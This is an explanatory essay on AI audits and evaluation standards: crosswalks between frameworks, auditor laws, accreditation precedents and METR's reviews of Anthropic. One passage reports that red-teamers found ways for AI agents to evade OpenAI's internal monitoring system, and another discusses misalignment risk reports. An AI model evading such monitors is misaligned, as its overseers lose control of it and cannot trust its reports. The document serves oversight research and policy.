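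Even with the same test, two frameworks can give different results if their thresholds differ. If Y adopted the typing test but allowed a fall of only 2 points, System 1 would still pass one framework and fail the other. AI Verify leaves the threshold to each company, so two companies can both answer "yes" to the same check with very different scores.

### The case for common metrics

Some researchers want countries to agree on what developers measure and how they report it. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose an AI "nutrition label", a file in a standard format that computers can read and compare. It would cover bias, energy use and the origins of the training data. Laws would still define what is acceptable, and technical standards would set out how a company shows that it complies.

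Wasi and colleagues argue mainly from cost. The same system may count as low risk in one country and high risk in another, so its developer has to repeat assessments and rewrite documents, which is hardest for small companies. They cite a precedent from software, the *bill of materials*, a list of a program's components in a standard format. It spread without a treaty because the US government required it from suppliers.

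The proposal is strongest on energy because energy has a unit, and two laboratories that run the same task on the same hardware by the same method should get similar figures. The origins of training data need recording more than measuring, but a common format would make the records easier to compare.

Bias is much harder to standardize. Wasi and colleagues accept that no definition of fairness is correct everywhere. Their label would require developers to report one overall measure and one that compares groups, and to explain their choice. Two developers could therefore enter different measures in the same field, and the numbers would not be comparable even though a computer could read both.

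Raza and colleagues try to make different kinds of results easier to read by converting each score to a band from 0 (unacceptable) to 4 (excellent). They report eight dimensions separately so that high ability cannot hide poor safety. A system that takes unsafe actions at least 20% of the time gets a 0 for safety, whatever its other safety results. This is a sensible way to present results, but the bands depend on the choice of thresholds, and the researchers have not yet validated the framework in practice.

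### The case for national differences

Some differences between frameworks reflect different laws and values. AI Verify tells companies to use national rules to decide which characteristics, such as religion or nationality, need protection. Its examples are Singapore's guidelines on fair employment and Britain's Equality Act.

Even countries that protect the same groups may want different measures of fairness. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for jobs, and 60 in the first group and 30 in the second are qualified. A perfectly accurate hiring tool selects exactly those 90 people. The tool is fair if the measure is how often qualified people in each group are selected, because it selects all of them, but unfair if the measure is each group's overall selection rate, because those rates are 60% and 30%. AI Verify offers both kinds of measure. An international committee that chose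 one of them would be making social policy for every country that adopted its standard.

Common standards can also protect large companies. Wasi and colleagues acknowledge that standards have become trade barriers when dominant firms controlled them or smaller firms could not afford to comply. If every country used the same test, a weakness in it could also go unnoticed everywhere.

These are good reasons to let each country set its own thresholds and definitions of fairness, but weaker reasons for reporting results in incompatible ways. A common format could require both pairs of figures from the hiring example, 100% against 100% and 60% against 30%, and let each country decide which pair matters.

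### Turning a crosswalk into evidence

To find out whether two matched requirements give the same result, someone has to run both tests on the same systems. Including some shared questions would help explain any difference. If the results differ on each framework's own questions but match on the shared ones, the questions are probably the cause. If the results also differ on the shared questions, the cause is more likely to be the scoring or the threshold.

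Suppose testers apply the robustness tests of frameworks X and Y to 20 systems, with these results:

| | Pass under Y | Fail under Y |
|---|---|---|
| Pass under X | 11 | 3 |
| Fail under X | 2 | 4 |

The two frameworks' tests agree on 15 of the 20 systems, or 75%. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, because both tests pass most systems. Two unrelated tests with the same pass rates would agree on about 56% of systems on average, and on 15 or more of the 20 about one time in 13. The testers would need more systems before claiming that the tests measure something similar.

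The five disagreements would be the most useful part of the results, so the testers should publish them in detail. If the three systems that passed only under X had all failed under Y because of attacks, a government might accept X for a tool that only a company's staff use, but require Y for a public chatbot.

Singapore's testing scheme already has some of what such a comparison needs, because it brings together real AI products and specialist firms that could run a second country's method alongside their own. IMDA and NIST would first have to choose tests specific enough to compare. They would also have to agree on pass marks or compare the scores directly, because AI Verify lets each company set its own pass marks.

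## Auditors of AI developers, and who checks the auditors

A company that fills in Singapore's checklist by itself vouches for its own product, but lawmakers increasingly want an outsider to vouch for the most advanced AI. An *auditor* checks whether a company does what a law, a standard or its own policy requires, and may also test its models. From 2028 Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year, and six companies have promised the White House that they will hire one by the end of 2026. An auditor can be incompetent or too eager to please the company that pays it, and other industries have spent decades trying to guard against both problems.

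### Who has to let auditors in

| | Illinois's SB 315 | EU Code of Practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of the most advanced models with annual revenue above $500 million | Signatories whose models could pose "systemic risk" | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX |
| What the outsider does | Audits compliance with the Act's rules on safety frameworks, every year | Evaluates models, with some exceptions | Monitors model safety |
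| Timing | From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, if later | Published in 2025 | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | The Code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it carries fines | None |

The Illinois law passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. A summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins gives the revenue threshold above which a developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the framework must cover how the developer secures the weights of unreleased models and how it makes sure that staff follow the framework.

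The auditor checks compliance with these requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An audit could therefore show that a company had skipped a safety test it promised to run, without showing whether the test was any good. Such a limited check would still be useful. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had been off for 133 million chats with contractors over eleven months, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports. An auditor comparing the company's policy with its records might have caught this sooner.

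Illinois sets rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, while California and New York require no audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and a summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days, according to the software distributor Carahsoft. But the developer still hires the auditor, and the fines are small. For a company at the revenue threshold, the maximum fine for a first violation is 0.2% of annual revenue.

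The EU's AI Act does not explicitly require audits of how companies evaluate their models (Fortune, 2026). The Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, goes further and asks that evaluations have *internal validity* (the result reflects the model and not a fault in the test), *external validity* (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility. It also asks developers to use qualified outside evaluators and give them free access to the models. A company can skip outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and found nobody suitable. The second exception is realistic because there are few evaluators, but it could reward a company for not looking very hard.

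The White House accord dates from September 2026 and had no deadlines until December. By 31 December each company must form an internal safety team, hire the auditor and announce how it will introduce internal controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should ensure that models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and that no date is set for the auditors to finish their work. The announced deadlines also leave open what qualifies someone as an auditor and how much the public will learn.

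Demand for AI audits is likely to grow because California and dozens of countries also want to make them mandatory, according to News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

### How other fields vouch for their testers

The main international standard for testing laboratories, ISO/IEC 17025, requires a laboratory to be impartial, validate its methods, account for uncertainty and keep records that let someone else follow what it did. An accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), sends assessors to watch the staff work. If the assessors are satisfied, the body accredits the laboratory for a list of named tests and reassesses it regularly.

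Accreditation bodies also check one another. Under an international arrangement signed in 2000, teams from other countries assess each member, and members then promote one another's accreditations as equally reliable. For example, a regulator in Brazil can accept a test report from an accredited Japanese laboratory it has never heard of.

Assessors can see whether a laboratory works carefully, but a careful laboratory can still get the wrong answer. *Proficiency tests* look for this in much the same way as key comparisons do. Suppose an organiser sends many laboratories water that contains 10 micrograms of lead per litre, and expects competent ones to vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. The usual score is

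z = (laboratory's result − reference value) ÷ standard deviation.

A laboratory that reports 10.6 has a z-score of 1.2, which is fine. One that reports 11.8 has a z-score of 3.6. A score above 3 or below -3 normally means the laboratory has to find out what went wrong, and an accreditation body can suspend its accreditation for that test if it doesn't.

AI auditors have no established test of this kind, but one would not be hard to design. An organiser could create records for an imaginary AI company and plant 20 faults in them, such as a safety test that staff ran on the wrong version of a model. An auditor that found 16 would deserve more trust than one that found 9, provided it didn't also flag everything else as faulty.

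### The pieces that exist for AI

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify companies against the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001. The requirements cover what auditors must know about AI and how they carry out an audit. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can show that a company has a sound process for assessing risks, but not that any particular model passed a test.

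AEF-1 is closer to what governments need for advanced models. It sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluation's independence, access and transparency. It is voluntary, and the evaluators wrote it themselves through the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluation organisations. In July 2026, the AI institutes issued guidance for outside evaluators on running tests. Singapore has started to accredit testing firms, though mainly for companies that build products on top of AI models.

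Established accreditation bodies are also taking an interest. UKAS and the TIC Council, a trade association for testing and certification companies, formed a consortium on AI. IAF, the international association of accreditation bodies, has joined it. The consortium's published aims are so far general, such as promoting safe and ethical AI.

In principle, an accreditation body could already assess an AI laboratory under ISO/IEC 17025. Its assessors could check that the laboratory recorded the model's version, ran the tasks as described and calculated the uncertainty correctly. They would have more trouble with the requirement to validate methods, because there is no agreed way to show that a set of hacking puzzles measures the danger a government cares about.

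### How a paid certifier missed a fraud

In March 2010 French inspectors went to the factory of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a company in the south of France, after reports that its breast implants ruptured unusually often. They found that PIP was filling the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP's implants.

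Manufacturers of riskier medical devices in Europe must hire a *notified body*, a private organisation that a government has authorised to check them. PIP, an implant maker, chose and paid the German company TÜV Rheinland, which assessed its quality system and later its design documents. TÜV Rheinland made eight announced visits between 1998 and 2008. The EU's Court of Justice later recorded that TÜV Rheinland never looked at PIP's business records or had the implants inspected. PIP's staff hid the industrial gel used in the implants, and its paperwork, before the auditors arrived.

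Comparing the factory's gel purchases with its output might have exposed the fraud. Suppose a factory makes 50,000 implants a year, each holding 0.3 litres of gel, so it needs 15,000 litres a year. If its invoices show that it bought only 3,000 litres of the approved gel, the other 12,000 litres must have come from somewhere else.

In 2013 a French court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for fraud. The courts found it much harder to decide what TÜV Rheinland had done wrong, since PIP had deceived it too. A German patient sued TÜV Rheinland, and in February 2017 the Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, and had to take all the necessary steps only when it had evidence that a device might break the rules. In June 2017 Germany's highest civil court rejected the patient's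 claim. French courts contradicted one another for years before an appeal court in Paris found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017 and applied since May 2021, fills many of the gaps in the old rules. Notified bodies must now visit manufacturers at least once a year, and at least once every five years they must visit unannounced and test samples. For the riskiest devices they should, where appropriate, check that the quantity of material matches the quantity in the finished products. A lead auditor should not normally spend more than three consecutive years on the same manufacturer. The manufacturer still chooses and pays the notified body.

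An auditor who reads only the documents an AI company provides would be in much the same position as TÜV Rheinland. Computing records could serve the same purpose as the gel invoices. If a company's data centres ran 100 large training runs in a year and its safety team has records of monitoring 70, the auditor should ask about the other 30.

### What private evaluators have found

In the summer of 2026, Rein of METR, the non-profit evaluator, and Kaufman of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks testing the system that watches OpenAI's own AI agents for misbehaviour (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026). They could read OpenAI's internal code and documents, and they interviewed about a dozen of its researchers and engineers. They mainly wanted to know what share of the agents' work the system covered and whether an agent could disable or evade it.

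The evaluators found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and found that the system did not cover *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to every reinforcement learning run for its most capable models. It was already making changes during the exercise, so the evaluators may not deserve all the credit. Nobody could have found these gaps by testing a finished model.

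METR's review of Anthropic, also published in October, involved much less access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions as low, up from very low in February. The reviewers' best guess was that this rating was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

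METR had already reached an unwelcome verdict in May, when it concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from AI automating research was very low (METR, 2026). An evaluator that depended on pleasing Anthropic would probably have been less critical.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team's six members received company hardware and a place to work, and Anthropic has no veto over their risk analyses, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). With this wider access, the team agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research (METR, *Review of the "Risks from automated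 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

Anthropic can still redact confidential information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been removed, so readers know the report is incomplete. But METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement where another expert might have disagreed.

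Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had warned about this a few weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly. Cotra also thinks much talk of "auditing" is premature, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. An outside team may do more good by investigating an open question, as scientists do, than by checking a list of claims.

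### Can an evaluator be too close?

Gyges (2026), the most severe critic of the new arrangement, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. An accountant would generally have to step aside from auditing people they had lived with or dated.

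Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. These rules don't cover friendships, and they can be hard to apply even to financial ties. For example, the consulting firm Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, has also had a commercial partnership with the company since 2025.

METR's critical reviews are good evidence against the charge that it tells Anthropic what it wants to hear, but they don't give METR any authority over Anthropic. If Anthropic ended the arrangement after a damaging report, METR could complain in public but would lose its access.

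### A clearinghouse for auditors

In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposed to stop developers from choosing their own auditors. Congress would create a federal clearinghouse to oversee auditing firms and accredit those that met minimum standards. AI companies that opted in would pay fees to support the system. When a company needed an audit, the clearinghouse would assign the auditor.

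The proposal contrasts AI with cars, toys, aircraft and medicines, whose makers cannot simply certify their own products. It says that AI safety claims still depend entirely on tests run by the developers or by vendors they select. This is slightly overstated, because public institutes in Britain and the United States also test AI models.

The best evidence for assigning auditors comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Economists including Esther Duflo ran an experiment at nearly 500 plants. At about half of them, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other staff repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants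 then polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from taking away the factories' choice. It also had an advantage that AI audits lack, because pollution has a unit of measurement and someone else could measure the same chimney and catch a false report.

The clearinghouse itself faces several objections. Because the fees are voluntary, a developer that expected a bad report could stay out. The government could reduce this problem by buying AI only from participants, but a company with few federal customers might not care. Qualified evaluators are also scarce. If only two accredited firms can assess whether a model helps people make biological weapons, it makes little difference who picks between them. And if Cotra is right that the science is immature, minimum standards could lock in weak methods and exclude the people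 trying to invent better ones.

The clearinghouse would be under direct government oversight, so an administration that wanted to protect or punish a particular company could put pressure on whoever assigned the auditors. The Federation of American Scientists prefers private auditors under federal oversight partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, but the clearinghouse might not be independent either.

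A pooled fund would avoid some of these problems. Tech Policy Press describes an independently managed fund that would pay assessors with strong internal security and a record of testing AI systems. Auditors' income would not depend on any one company's goodwill, and the government would not control their assignments, but the fund could not force an unwilling company to give them access.

### What a public body would add

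The most obvious thing private evaluators lack is legal authority. A public body could be given the power to demand records, inspect without notice and keep its access after publishing a damaging report. Neither the British institute nor the American centre, whose role has changed several times since 2023, has those powers now. Without them, a government evaluator would depend on a company's cooperation much as METR does.

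A public body could also review evidence that developers withhold from the public. Anthropic, for example, redacted METR's evidence partly to keep it from competitors. Officials with a legal duty of confidentiality could read the full versions from every developer and notice if one company's auditor accepted evidence that another's would have rejected. They could report that finding without revealing the confidential details.

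Private teams would probably still do most of the detailed work. They can pay staff more than governments usually do, and METR and Redwood have shown that companies will give private teams access that company lawyers might resist giving a regulator. The public body would then mainly check the auditors, through accreditation, proficiency tests and repeat audits.

Repeat audits would have to work differently than they do in larger industries. The EU's annual review of 4% of software security certificates makes sense when there are hundreds of them. If the six companies in the White House accord each had one audit a year, the same rate would mean one review about every four years. A public body could instead recheck a small part of every audit, such as one month of monitoring records, and choose the month only after the auditor had finished.
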